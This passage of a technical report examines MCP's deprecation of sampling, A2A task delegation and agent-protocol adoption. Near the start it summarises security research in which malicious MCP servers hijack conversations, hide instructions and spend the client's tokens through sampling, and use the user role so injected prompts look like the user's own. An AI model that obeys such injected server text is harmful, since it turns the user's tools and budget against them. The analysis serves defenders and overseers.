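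The story stayed hidden because the assistant condensed the tool's output before displaying it, and the full text appeared only in the raw server log. Unit 42 notes that other applications may show more of the output. Its demonstrations prove that approval and display can fail in a real application, but not how common the problem is, because it tested only one product and didn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

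Only the resource theft clearly depends on sampling. Without it, a malicious server could still hijack a conversation or try to trigger other tools by putting the same instructions in an ordinary tool result, which the host also passes to the model. Spending the client's tokens on a separate task is harder without sampling, although a very long tool result would also cost the client money.

*Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, January 2026) examined whether users of Claude Desktop and two coding tools, Cursor and Continue, can tell who wrote a prompt. It reports that none of the three marked prompts from servers as different from the user's own. The paper argues that MCP is partly at fault, because it lets a server use the `user` role without requiring the application to show where the text came from. It proposes an addition to the protocol, AttestMCP, that would require applications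 to label the source.

That criticism of the specification still holds, since the current text recommends a review screen but requires no label. The finding about the three applications is weaker. Model Context Protocol's community-maintained list, *Example Clients*, shows none of them as supporting sampling, and an application that never answers sampling requests has nothing to label. The paper also shows a server declaring the sampling capability, which under MCP the client declares. Maloyan and Namiot measured a 67% success rate for attacks through sampling, but they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, all from 2024, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

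### Why the project deprecated sampling

*MCP Is Deprecating Sampling, Roots, and Logging* (Dumbris, 2026) reported that Kurtis Van Gent, one of MCP's core maintainers, filed SEP-2577, the proposal to retire sampling, on April 15, 2026. This was less than five months after the revision that added tools to sampling. The proposal also covered roots, which tell servers which folders to work in, and logging, which lets servers send log messages to clients.

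The MCP proposal SEP-2577 gives three reasons for dropping sampling. Sampling is hard to implement properly because a client needs approval screens, a way of choosing models, security checks and, since SEP-1577, support for tool loops. Few clients had adopted it, even though it had been available since MCP launched in November 2024. Servers can also call a model provider directly, which gives them full control over the model and its settings. The maintainers judged that sampling and the two other features covered by the proposal had the weakest adoption for their complexity.

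The proposal also calls sampling the most security-sensitive of the three features, because it exposes clients to prompt injection and data theft, and concludes that removing it "reduces this risk". It adds that deprecation introduces no new security concerns, but does not discuss what happens to the user's data when a server sends it directly to a model provider, or whether the client would know.

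Sampling could have become an optional extension, as tasks did. The maintainers rejected this because many clients and servers already had sampling built in. Under the rules for extensions, software must behave as if an extension did not exist unless the other side supports it, and adding that logic to existing development kits for several protocol versions would have been complicated and error-prone.

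Deprecation gives developers time to adapt. MCP added a feature in March 2025 and removed it that June without warning. Model Context Protocol cites this case in the policy it has since adopted, which guarantees at least twelve months between deprecation and removal. According to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*, sampling can be removed no earlier than the first revision released on or after July 28, 2027. Even then, removal requires a further decision by the maintainers, and programs that use an older revision will keep the feature.

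### What still works

The announcement that sampling "still works" is true of the feature but not of all existing code. Older servers send a sampling request as a separate message while a tool is running, and connections under the July 2026 revision have no channel for such messages. The project's development kits handle the change as follows:

| Function | Connection under a 2025 revision | Connection under the July 2026 revision |
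|---|---|---|
| Python, `create_message()` | Works, with a warning, if the connection allows messages from the server | Gives a warning, then fails |
| Python, `Sample(...)` | Works, on the same condition | Works, through `input_required` |
| TypeScript, `requestSampling` | Works | Fails, so the server must return `input_required` |
| Ruby client with a sampling function | Works | Answers requests inside `input_required`, with a deprecation warning |

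Model Context Protocol's *Sampling and roots* recommends that Python developers who still need sampling use the `Sample(...)` form, because the development kit then chooses the right method for each connection. The request has to be identical each time the client repeats the call, so the server should build it only from the tool's arguments and other stable data. If the client has not declared support for sampling, the call fails with an error instead of sending a request the client cannot handle.

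The documentation gives mixed advice about what to use instead of sampling. Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* suggests replacing the old Python function with `input_required`, which keeps the work on the client's model. Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, the page for TypeScript developers, recommends calling a provider from the server "with your own API key", a secret code that identifies a paying customer to the provider. The TypeScript advice matches the specification and is the only long-term option if the maintainers remove sampling.

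### What the client can no longer see

With sampling, the client can see when a server requests a model's output. It can record the prompt, the answer and the name of any tool involved, and it can refuse the request. A gateway between client and server could do the same. The client's operator also sees the cost, since the tokens appear on its own account and count towards any spending limit there. If the server calls a model directly instead, the operator receives only the finished tool result.

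Developers who chose sampling made much the same argument. Vaz, an engineer at the software company SmartBear, objects in conference slides that without sampling, model calls "happen silently inside the server" and users cannot see, edit or reject them. The maintainers of discord-mcp, a server for the chat service Discord, used sampling in five tools for tasks such as summarizing conversations. They reasoned that calling a model directly would bypass the client's budget tracking and make it hard to work out what an agent's loop had cost.

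The fullest account is DocuMCP's *ADR-014*, which records a decision to replace a server's built-in model client with sampling. It warns that a model inside the server bypasses the policies, spending limits and consent that govern the host's model. The built-in client also sent users' code to outside providers that the host had not authorized, and one session could run up charges on two accounts with "no unified visibility". MCP now recommends the opposite change. DocuMCP's reasons are sound as a description of how the software works, but none of these projects measured how often users inspected a sampling request.

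Under sampling, the law firm sends the contract to the third company, and the only model provider involved is the one the firm already uses. If the company switches to direct calls, the contract also goes to a provider the company chooses, which the firm may not have approved.

However, sampling showed the client only part of a server's model use. A sampling request revealed that a model was involved, but a server could also call a provider directly, so the absence of requests didn't show that it used no model. A company that wanted to hide its use of a model could avoid the feature. Even a server that used sampling could request a harmless summary of a contract from the client's model and send the same contract to three other models without the client knowing.

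Few client applications supported sampling. In May 2026, 17 of the 113 entries in Model Context Protocol's list of clients included it, two of them only in part. VS Code, which is very widely used, was among the 17, so the share of users with access to sampling was probably larger than the share of applications that supported it. ChatGPT, Claude Desktop, Claude Code and Cursor were not among them. In October, *MCP Clients*, a page on the independent site modelcontextprotocol.info, compared the documentation of five clients and found sampling only in VS Code's. The page also reported a test in which Claude Code connected to a server and did not declare the feature. Servers that needed a model while working with these other clients already had to find one elsewhere, so the deprecation changes almost nothing for those clients' users.

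Removing sampling also benefits the client's operator. Under sampling, the server decides how much model use to request and the client pays for it, which made Unit 42's resource theft possible. A server that pays its own provider has a strong incentive to keep its prompts short. Removal also closes one channel through which outsiders can send instructions to the client's model. But the risk from ordinary tool results remains, and the data now also goes to the server's provider, so the proposal's claim of a net gain in security seems plausible for hosts with poor approval screens and doubtful for those with good ones.

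For an operator that bans delegation, the more lasting loss is control over whether a server can use a model. A client can turn sampling off by not declaring the feature, and a server with no model of its own must then fail or do the job with ordinary code. Either outcome respects the ban. Once that server has its own account with a model provider, the same tool call succeeds through a model that the operator cannot detect or turn off. Today this affects the minority of servers built around sampling, but it also rules out a possible future policy of accepting only tools that send all their model use through the client.

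Tracing could restore some of the lost visibility. The July 2026 revision standardizes labels that let software trace a request through several systems, and the Model Context Protocol project describes a trace that follows a tool call into the server and on to "whatever the server calls downstream". A company that runs both the agent and the server could use such a trace to find the server's direct calls to a model provider. If an outside company runs the server, it would have to share its records, which MCP does not require.

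## Agent2Agent, a protocol for giving tasks to remote agents

Delegation is more explicit in A2A than in MCP, because a client uses A2A to hand work to an agent. The protocol standardizes how the client finds the agent, sends it a task and tracks the task until it ends. It doesn't specify how the agent does the work, so a job can finish without the client learning which model did it, or whether any model did.

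### The Agent Card and the choice of interface

Suppose a fourth company offers to review contracts for the law firm, this time through an A2A agent. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* requires every remote agent to make an Agent Card available. The contract agent's card might look like this, with the web addresses left out:

```json
{"name": "Contract Review Agent",
 "description": "Reviews supply contracts and reports their main terms",
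 "version": "1.2.0",
 "provider": {"organization": "Example Legal Services", "url": "..."},
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"},
   {"url": "...", "protocolBinding": "HTTP+JSON", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "pushNotifications": false},
 "securitySchemes": {
   "token": {"httpAuthSecurityScheme": {"scheme": "Bearer"}}},
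 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["application/json"],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "contract-terms",
    "name": "Contract terms",
    "description": "Finds the parties, end date and notice period",
    "tags": ["contracts"],
    "examples": ["When does this agreement end?"]}]}
```

The main fields are:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `version` | What the agent is, in the provider's own words |
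| `provider` | Optional: the organization that runs it |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Its addresses in order of preference, each with a transport and a protocol version |
| `capabilities` | Optional features, such as streaming |
| `securitySchemes`, `securityRequirements` | The login methods it accepts and the ones it requires |
| `defaultInputModes`, `defaultOutputModes` | The file formats it takes and returns |
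| `skills` | The kinds of work it offers, with descriptions, tags and sample requests |
| `signatures` | Optional digital signatures |

Most tools first look for the card at a fixed path on the agent's domain, `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. A client can also get it from a registry, or a developer can enter it by hand. Rijo (2026) notes in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* that A2A defines no standard way to query a registry.

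An agent's public card may not list all its skills, because the agent can offer logged-in clients an extended card with extra skills that depend on their level of access. A person who reviews only the public card before approving an agent may therefore not know everything it can do for a logged-in client.

The client then goes down the list of interfaces and uses the first one it supports. A2A has three standard transports: JSON-RPC, plain web requests with JSON, and gRPC, which uses a compact binary format. All three must offer the same functions, so the choice doesn't affect what the client can delegate. An interface may include a `tenant` value, which the client must copy into every request. Providers use this value to run several agents behind one address, so an operator that approves an address may be approving more than one agent.

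Finally, the client has to log in if the card requires it. The card can name any of five methods, from a simple API key to mutual TLS, in which both sides present certificates. The client must obtain the key or token outside A2A, and the server checks it on every request. An agent without credentials can read such a card but can't send any work. Somebody usually has to arrange access first, which gives the operator a chance to refuse.

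### Sending work

The firm's client sends the contract with a `SendMessage` request:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31, "method": "SendMessage",
 "params": {
   "message": {
     "messageId": "msg-1",
     "role": "ROLE_USER",
     "parts": [
       {"text": "Report the parties, end date and notice period."},
       {"text": "SUPPLY AGREEMENT between Acme Ltd...",
        "filename": "contract.txt"}]},
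   "configuration": {"returnImmediately": true}}}
```

A message consists of parts, each holding text, a file, a link to a file or structured data. The role `ROLE_USER` marks a message from the client, whether a person or a model wrote it. Unlike an MCP tool, an A2A skill has no input schema, only a description and a list of accepted formats. The client's model therefore has to choose what to request and how much background to include.

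The remote agent can answer in two ways. For a simple request it may return a direct message, which completes the exchange. Otherwise it creates a task and returns the identifier:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 31,
 "result": {
   "task": {
     "id": "task-58",
     "contextId": "ctx-9",
     "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_WORKING"}}}}
```

The remote agent makes this choice, so the client has to handle both answers. The `contextId` groups related tasks and messages into one conversation, so if the remote agent has kept the contract, the firm could ask a follow-up question without sending it again.

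The client received this reply straight away because it set `returnImmediately` to true. By default, `SendMessage` doesn't return until the task ends or pauses. Ghumare considers this default sensible for a five-second answer but bad for a twenty-minute research job, and suspects it is the cause whenever a developer complains that calls to an agent time out at the gateway.

### The states of a task

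A task can be in one of eight meaningful states. A ninth, `TASK_STATE_UNSPECIFIED`, covers unknown cases. Each name begins with `TASK_STATE_`, which the table omits:

| State | Meaning | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| `SUBMITTED` | The agent has acknowledged the task | Active |
| `WORKING` | The agent is processing it | Active |
| `INPUT_REQUIRED` | The agent needs more information | Paused |
| `AUTH_REQUIRED` | The agent needs authorization | Paused |
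| `COMPLETED` | The task succeeded | Finished |
| `FAILED` | The task ended in an error | Finished |
| `CANCELED` | The task stopped before completion | Finished |
| `REJECTED` | The agent declined to do it | Finished |

A finished task accepts no further messages. If the firm wants a correction, its client has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

A task pauses for input much as it does in MCP's Tasks extension. If the contract mentions an amendment that is missing from the file, the contract agent asks for it, and the client sends it in a new `SendMessage` request with the same task identifier.

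An agent may instead pause for authorization, such as a person's approval to delete something or an access token for another service. The A2A Protocol specification gives the example of a token to call "an API or another agent". The agent normally has to attach a message explaining what it needs, so this pause can reveal that a remote agent intends to pass work to another agent.

Such requests can also travel up a chain. Suppose the contract agent has delegated a search of the company register to a third agent, and the search agent needs a paid account:

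1. The search agent sets its task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
2. The contract agent, as the search agent's client, can't supply the account. It sets its own task to `AUTH_REQUIRED`.
3. The law firm's client receives the request and asks a person at the firm.
4. The person gives the credential to the search agent, preferably over a separate secure connection.

The specification recommends the separate connection because every agent in the chain may be able to read a credential sent in A2A messages. Once the search agent has the credential, it may resume work without waiting for a message from its client.

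But the firm learns of this chain only because the search agent lacked something. If the contract agent already had an account with the search agent, neither task would need to pause, and the firm would see only `WORKING`. An agent can also ask a person for approval directly, without involving the client.

### Following the work and collecting the result

A client can follow a task in three ways:

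| Method | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Polling | The client sends `GetTask` at intervals | Updates arrive late, and many requests bring no news |
| Streaming | The client holds a connection open and receives updates as they happen | The client may miss messages if the connection drops |
| Push notifications | The remote agent sends updates to a web address that the client has registered | The remote agent must be able to reach that address |

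Polling works with every agent, while the card must declare support for the other two. The example card offers streaming but not push notifications.

The results arrive as artifacts, such as documents, images or structured data. When the contract agent finishes, a `GetTask` request returns:

```json
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 34,
 "result": {
   "id": "task-58",
   "contextId": "ctx-9",
   "status": {"state": "TASK_STATE_COMPLETED"},
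   "artifacts": [
     {"artifactId": "terms-1",
      "name": "Contract terms",
      "parts": [
        {"data": {"parties": ["Acme Ltd", "Borealis GmbH"],
                  "endDate": "2027-12-31",
                  "noticeDays": 90}}]}]}}
```

A2A keeps artifacts separate from messages, which are for instructions, questions and progress reports. The remote agent decides which messages to keep in a task's history, and the specification warns clients not to rely on messages for critical information, so an operator that wants a complete record of an exchange has to save its own copy of the messages as they arrive.

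Version 1.0 added `ListTasks`, which returns the tasks that a logged-in client is allowed to see. It is mainly for clients that have lost their task identifiers. An operator could also use it to check what its agents have sent to a particular remote agent, but only while the remote agent keeps its records. `CancelTask` is a weaker control because the remote agent must try to cancel the task but may not succeed.

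### What an opaque agent hides

A2A assumes that every remote agent may be opaque, meaning that its caller can't see its inner workings. None of the standard fields in A2A's cards, messages, tasks or artifacts reports how an agent works:

| What a supervisor may want to know | What A2A requires the agent to disclose |
|---|---|
| Who runs the agent? | Nothing, because `provider` is optional |
| Which model does it use, if any? | Nothing |
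| Which tools and data did it use? | Nothing |
| What did it do, and in what order? | Only the task's current state |
| Did it pass the work to another agent? | Nothing, unless it asks the client for authorization to do so |

The designers wanted agents from different companies and frameworks to work together through what they declare and exchange, without access to each other's internals. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) advertises that agents can delegate parts of a job without sharing their memory. Opacity also protects the caller, because the contract agent sees only what the law firm's client sends, not the firm's other files or the conversation that led to the request.

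A second reason is that the remote agent can change its methods during a job. On the protocol's first anniversary, Google's *How A2A is Building a World of Collaborative Agents* gave the example of FoldRun, an agent that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. FoldRun chooses among three prediction models (AlphaFold 2, OpenFold 3 and Boltz-2) depending on the molecule, and adjusts its settings according to the confidence of its predictions. Scientists can use it without setting up the genetic databases and specialized processors it relies on. A caller that had to specify each step in advance would need much of the remote agent's expertise.

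That freedom makes the work harder to supervise. A laboratory may need to know which of the three models produced a structure before it publishes the result. FoldRun could report this in an artifact, but A2A doesn't require it to. The supervisor must check the result directly, which is feasible for a contract's end date but much harder for the structure of a novel protein.

Onward delegation is even harder to supervise, because it may leave no trace in the result. If the amendment to the supply contract is in German, the contract agent might send it to a translation agent at another company. The task's state would remain `WORKING`, and the final artifact would contain the same three fields. The law firm, which has promised to keep the contract confidential, would see no sign that a third company had received part of it.

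A2A lets remote agents keep their reasoning and tool calls private but doesn't require them to, and some agents share theirs in progress updates. A caller can require these updates as a condition of using an agent, but A2A gives it no way to check that they are complete.

### Versions of A2A

The first tagged release of A2A, version 0.1.0, appeared on May 19, 2025. Version 0.3 followed that July, and 1.0 changed many of the names on which clients and monitoring software rely. Ghumare lists the differences, which include:

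| | 2025 versions | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| The card's file name | `agent.json`, then `agent-card.json` from 0.3 | `agent-card.json` |
| The agent's address | A single `url` | A list, `supportedInterfaces` |
| The request that sends work | `tasks/send` or `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| A task in progress | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |

Both versions are still in use. The project's JavaScript development kit reached version 1.0 only in July 2026, four months after the specification. An agent can serve old and new clients by listing each interface on its card under both versions. Clients of version 1.0 must state their version in the `A2A-Version` header of every request, and servers treat a request without that header as version 0.3. A filter that recognizes only the new names would miss the older traffic. The specification's own table of card fields has `securityRequirements`,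 but its sample card still uses `security`.

According to Rijo, the stable version in November 2026 was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate, a near-final version for testing. It is unclear whether 1.1 will add anything about onward delegation. Under version 1.0, which applies for now, a card has no standard field for an agent to state that it passes work to others or to promise that it doesn't.

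### Eon's deployment

Eon, a cloud data company, uses A2A inside an assistant called Buzz. Rachel Neriya Schifter of Eon described it in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (August 2026). Buzz answers plain-language questions about a company's cloud systems, customer records, support requests and call transcripts. It began as one agent with many tools and became a group of specialists, because a single question often involves several of these sources. A root agent now picks a specialist, passes on the question and assembles the reply.

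About twenty specialists run inside the same service as the root agent, which reaches them through ordinary function calls. Three had to move out, each for its own reason:

- The triage agent holds login credentials for Eon's production systems, which Buzz should not have. Eon also releases it together with the company's backend software.
- The Eon agent is responsible for the semantic layer, a shared set of tables, measures and business definitions. Eon updates it when the data model changes, not when Buzz does.
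- The third is any agent that a customer has built and wants to connect. It may use a framework that Eon doesn't run, and Eon will never see its code.

Eon could have written a custom interface for each of the first two, but it would have had to maintain the login, retry and streaming code itself. It couldn't write one for agents it had never seen, so it needed a shared interface that neither side had written specifically for the other, and it chose A2A.

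Buzz turns each remote agent's card into an ordinary tool for the root agent's model, named `ask_<agent>`. The card's skills and sample requests serve as the tool's description. For a question about failed jobs, for instance, the model chooses an `ask_<agent>` tool just as it would choose a weather tool. The program around the model then sends the A2A request.

An administrator at a customer's company can add an agent without help from Eon's developers by pasting in its web address and credentials. Buzz then fetches the agent's card and imports its skills, and the next question can go to the new agent. A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) says that agents can read each other's cards and delegate tasks "without manual intervention". At Eon, a person still has to connect each agent once, after which the model decides when to use it.

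Those decisions depend on the developer's own description of the agent, so a developer could exaggerate its skills to attract more questions, which may contain private data. Eon added a switch called `auto_route`, which separates agents the model may choose from agents it may use only when a user names them. Eon also checks every web address it receives, to prevent anyone from tricking Buzz into sending requests to private systems.

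Eon also uses MCP heavily, and chooses between the protocols based on who should be responsible for interpreting the data. An MCP server returns rows of data for the caller to interpret. When a caller asks the Eon agent a question, the agent decides which tables to combine and what a measure such as "active customer" means.

This is a good test of how much judgment a caller hands over, but a poor test of whether a model is behind the endpoint, because a fixed program with a built-in definition of "active customer" also decides what the answer means. Applying the test also requires knowing how the endpoint works, which Eon knows for its own agents but a gateway doesn't. By Eon's standard, the plain-language database tools described earlier would belong on the A2A side, yet developers do publish them through MCP.

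Eon found that A2A had no place for two pieces of information, the first being the identity of the person asking. "Active customer" can mean different things to different teams and regions, so the remote agent needs that identity to interpret the question. Eon writes the user and session into the context identifier, and the Eon agent then reads the data catalog with that user's access token. This works because Eon controls both the client and the remote agent. Version 1.0 of A2A advises clients not to create context identifiers unless they know how the server will process them, and a server that can't accept a client's identifier must reject the request. A customer's own agent may therefore never receive the user's identity.

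The second was provenance, a record of where an answer came from, which Eon calls the biggest gap it encountered. A colleague who reads "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" can't check the number without knowing which data and definitions produced it. Eon wrote an A2A extension called DataContext that sends this information alongside the text. Each extension has its own identifier, but A2A has no registry where other developers can look up its meaning. Only software that Eon or its partners have adapted can use the record, and agents built by anyone else are unlikely to supply one.

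Eon reports that adopting A2A added ways for its system to fail, but says it would choose the protocol again. The company's account appears on the website of the foundation that hosts A2A and gives no figures for errors or costs. Its complaints are still credible because they go against the interests of both the company and the foundation. Eon was using version 0.3, but version 1.0 still has no dedicated field for the asker's identity or for provenance.

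### What the A2A label is worth as evidence

An operator with a delegation ban can't assume that an endpoint that supports A2A has a model behind it. The project's own hello-world agent for beginners has a card, a record of its tasks and a skill named "Echo Bot", but it runs no language model. The instructions on A2A Protocol's *A2A Python SDK* start it with a single command. In Ghumare's shortened version of the code, the program creates a task, reports "Processing...", attaches a result and marks the task as completed. A client would see the same sequence of states from an agent that had spent an hour on research.

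Outside tutorials and tests, an A2A endpoint probably uses a model, although the protocol does not require one. The rules of A2A concern the form and order of messages, and ordinary code can follow them, so a company could put an A2A interface in front of a database or a price list. It would have little reason to do so, because a card, a task store and eight states are a lot of work for a lookup that MCP handles in one request, and companies that write software for A2A expect an agent at the other end.

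The absence of A2A is much weaker evidence. DialogBrain and Codex both offered whole agents as MCP tools without any A2A label. Delegation through A2A can also begin one step beyond what the operator can see. If Eon published Buzz as an MCP tool, an outside caller would send an ordinary tool call, and Buzz would make its A2A requests from Eon's network.

A hypothetical example shows how different the two inferences are. Suppose an operator's agents can reach 1,000 endpoints. Of these, 100 are model-backed, and 30 of those support A2A. The other 900 are plain tools, and 9 of those support A2A.

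| | Model-backed | Plain | Share that is model-backed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks A2A | 30 | 9 | 77% |
| Doesn't speak A2A | 70 | 891 | 7% |
| All endpoints | 100 | 900 | 10% |

Seeing an endpoint use A2A raises the probability that it is backed by a model from 10% to 77%, while not seeing A2A lowers it only to 7%. A gateway that blocked all A2A traffic would still let through 70 of the 100 model-backed endpoints. The true numbers will differ between operators, but the pattern holds wherever plain tools rarely use A2A and many agents don't use it either.

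It therefore makes sense for an operator that bans delegation to block A2A by default. This will occasionally block a plain tool by mistake, and the operator can add that tool to a list of exceptions once someone has checked it. For everything else that an agent can reach, the operator needs another kind of evidence.

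## Whether the protocols make delegation routine

By autumn 2026, calling a remote tool through MCP was an everyday operation. It is much less clear whether handing work to a remote model has become one too. The published figures mostly count supporters, software and tool calls, and there appears to be no count of MCP servers with a model behind them. Still, a plausible argument suggests that the two protocols push operators towards routine delegation:

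1. A common format removes the cost of integrating each new partner.
2. Machine-readable descriptions let an agent choose a partner at run time.
3. Built-in support on the major platforms makes delegation a setting instead of a project.
4. Delegation therefore becomes an ordinary step that nobody decides on case by case.

### What a common format saves

Suppose N calling applications each need to work with M services. Without a common format, developers have to write a connector for every pair, which makes N × M connectors. With one, each application and each service implements the format once, which makes N + M pieces of work:

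| Callers (N) | Services (M) | Separate connectors (N × M) | Common format (N + M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 25 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 70 |

In the last row, adding one more service would require 20 new connectors without the format but only one implementation with it. In the first row, the format saves no work in total, but the caller still gains because the services' developers do five of the six pieces of work.

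Jochen Schlosser, chief technology and product officer at the advertising software company Adform, estimates that custom deal integrations with the platforms that sell publishers' ad space take 250 to 350 days of work, compared with 50 days on a shared standard, a saving of at least 80% (Rijo, 2026, *Neither of ad tech's two AI agent protocols runs at scale*). This is one executive's estimate, and Adform has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also pays for such work and should know what it costs. A more widely repeated claim, that MCP makes agent deployment 40–60% faster, has even less evidence to support it. Dubach, in *MCP vs A2A in 2026*, looked for a primary source and found no survey, case study or named company.

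The N + M count assumes that everyone uses the same format. Advertising has two competing agent protocols, AAMP and AdCP, which overlap on thirteen functions, according to PPC Land's *Rival agentic ad protocols overlap on 13 functions, IAB Tech Lab says*. If every company supported both, the work would double to 2 × (N + M), for a total of 140 with 20 callers and 50 services. That is still far below 1,000, so a few rival formats weaken the argument only slightly.

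A larger problem is that writing the connector is only part of the work. The law firm still has to sign a contract with a new partner, obtain login credentials and decide whether the partner may see its clients' documents. Deloitte surveyed 501 senior US business leaders between April and June 2026, when both protocols were at least a year old. News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 67% still named the cost and complexity of integration as a barrier to using agents more widely, and 70% named an inability to trust and govern them. A common format makes integration easier but does little to help businesses trust and govern agents.

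MCP saves the same programming work whatever runs behind the endpoint. A company that adopts MCP to reach its databases can connect a remote agent published as an MCP tool with no further programming. It has already done most of the technical work that delegation requires, perhaps without intending to delegate.

### Choosing a partner at run time

A model already chooses among tools by their descriptions whenever it calls one through MCP. But it normally chooses from tools that someone has connected to the host, and finding a new partner on the open internet is harder. A2A has no standard way to query a registry. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* (March 2026) reported a similar gap in MCP, where no registry or crawler could determine what a server offered without connecting to it.

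The July 2026 revision of MCP added `server/discover`, a request that returns the protocol versions and features a server supports. Servers must implement it, but few did at first. *A2A vs. MCP* (Tamasevicius, 2026), updated on September 2, reports a test of 487 endpoints listed in a registry. Only 22 implemented the new request, and another 243 responded only to the older opening exchange. An agent that relied on the new request alone to find partners would have missed nearly all of the endpoints.

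Tool descriptions are often poor. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 856 tools by Hasan and colleagues, who found that 97.1% of the descriptions had at least one flaw and 56% did not state the tool's purpose clearly. It also cites Kate and colleagues, who found that performance fell by 7% to 85% as the number of available tools grew. *From Language to Action* (2026) also identifies finding the right tool as a frequent bottleneck for agents that use MCP. Newer models are probably better at choosing tools, but no model can reliably infer a purpose that the developer left out.

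Letting agents choose partners at run time therefore works best when they choose from a limited set that a person has approved, as at Eon. The protocols have not yet made it routine for an agent to find and use a service from an unfamiliar provider.

### Delegation as a setting

Major platforms have removed much of the remaining work. The Linux Foundation's April 2026 announcement lists A2A support in Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry and Copilot Studio and in Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Runtime. Google tells scientists they can "simply add" its protein-structure agent, FoldRun, to Gemini Enterprise or the Gemini command-line tool. In September, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for business agents that uses MCP, according to AI Central's *Ungovernable By Definition*. Huawei's open-source version also includes a development kit for A2A.

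Some platforms let one person authorize a connector for a whole organization. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize an MCP connector once. Employees then get access through their existing groups, and the connector is ready when they first log in. That one authorization can cover thousands of employees and every call their agents later make.

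So a person still approves the connection, but not each request. That approval can cover more than the person intended. Mastouri and colleagues examined 87 MCP servers that pass requests to a company's existing web interface, and found that 64 offered every tool by default, with no setting to leave some out. An administrator who connects such a server for one lookup also gives the model access to all its other tools, although some host applications can hide individual tools.

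Suppose the law firm's administrator connects the first company's contract server in January, when it runs only fixed code. In June the company puts an agent behind the same tool. Every employee who asks for a summary now delegates work to a remote model, though nobody at the firm has decided to allow it. This case fits the argument's conclusion better than anything in A2A, where the person who adds an endpoint at least knows that its owner calls it an agent.

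However, built-in support doesn't guarantee use. Sampling was part of MCP for twenty months before it was deprecated, but few client applications adopted it. Schlosser told the programme Trader Talk TV, Rijo's source, that very little money passed through either of two advertising protocols for agents, and that buyers want assistance more than autonomy. PPC Land notes that both protocols support communication through MCP and A2A, so advertising companies have been technically able to delegate this way but seldom do.

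### Support for A2A and its use

The best-known adoption figure for A2A is the number of organizations that support it. On April 9, 2026, the Linux Foundation announced that more than 150 did, up from more than 50 a year earlier. They included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, IBM, Microsoft, Salesforce and SAP. The announcement also mentions live deployments in supply chains, financial services, insurance and IT operations, but it doesn't define support or give the number of agents, customers or tasks. The total doesn't measure use, because a company that sells A2A software would count the same as one that sends a million tasks a day.

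Use may be much narrower. According to an illustration caption in Rijo's November 2026 explainer on A2A, 5 of 22 AI firms use the protocol. The caption does not identify the firms or define use, so the figure is only weak evidence. Even if the 22 were a random sample of AI firms, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 45%.

Surveys of companies that use agents are larger, but they don't measure remote delegation. In Deloitte's survey, 15% of the leaders reported coordinated deployments of several agents at scale, 43% were expanding their deployments and 42% were testing small numbers of agents, according to News Anyway. The 15% could include companies that run twenty coordinated agents entirely on their own systems, as Eon largely does. The figure still suggests that most large-scale work between agents had yet to happen in mid-2026.

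Advertising seems to be at an early stage in its use of agents. IAB Europe, a trade body, asked 47 people in the industry how much autonomy their systems had. Digiday's *AI is changing programmatic buying faster than who controls it* reports that 36 of them either had no agentic system in everyday use or had one that people directed or planned with.

### Downloads, calls and servers

MCP's figures are far larger. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that developers were downloading MCP's development kits more than 400 million times a month, four times the rate at the start of the year. But automated systems download the kits again whenever they rebuild a program, so one busy project can account for thousands of downloads. The figure shows that a lot of software includes MCP, but it doesn't measure how often agents use it.

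Figures for live calls are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that MCP tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August, after more than doubling in a month. It gives no absolute number, and growth from a small base can look dramatic. The email service Resend passed one million MCP calls in one month. Under30CEO's *API First Companies Lead the Race to Serve AI Agents* reports that agents' requests through the MCP server of Postman, a developer software company, exceeded two million a month by October, and that just over half of the tool calls created or changed something.

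These figures show that agents routinely use tools, but not that they delegate to other agents. The examples suggest that much of the traffic goes to plain tools. The Agentic AI Foundation describes ChatGPT checking a calendar, finding Slack messages and reading documents, and reports that calls for deployments and logs were among the most common at the hosting company Railway.

Several organizations have also tried to count MCP servers. The results below come from Anthropic (some as quoted in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, 2026), the news site gentic.news, Padilla's security study, and *MCP-Eco* (Tounoussi, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026), which compiled a dataset from directories, package registries and code searches.

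| Count | Date | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | End of 2025 | Active public servers, according to Anthropic | *Model-Native Computing Architecture* |
| 9,652 | May 2026 | Entries in the official MCP Registry | gentic.news |
| Over 21,000 | May 2026 | Public MCP endpoints that the scanning company Censys detected | Padilla |
| 78,302 | June 2026 | Software projects that may be MCP servers | Tounoussi and colleagues |
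| Over 950 | July 2026 | Servers in Claude's directory of connectors | Anthropic |
| 640 | July 2026 | Internet-facing servers that responded correctly to a direct test | Padilla |

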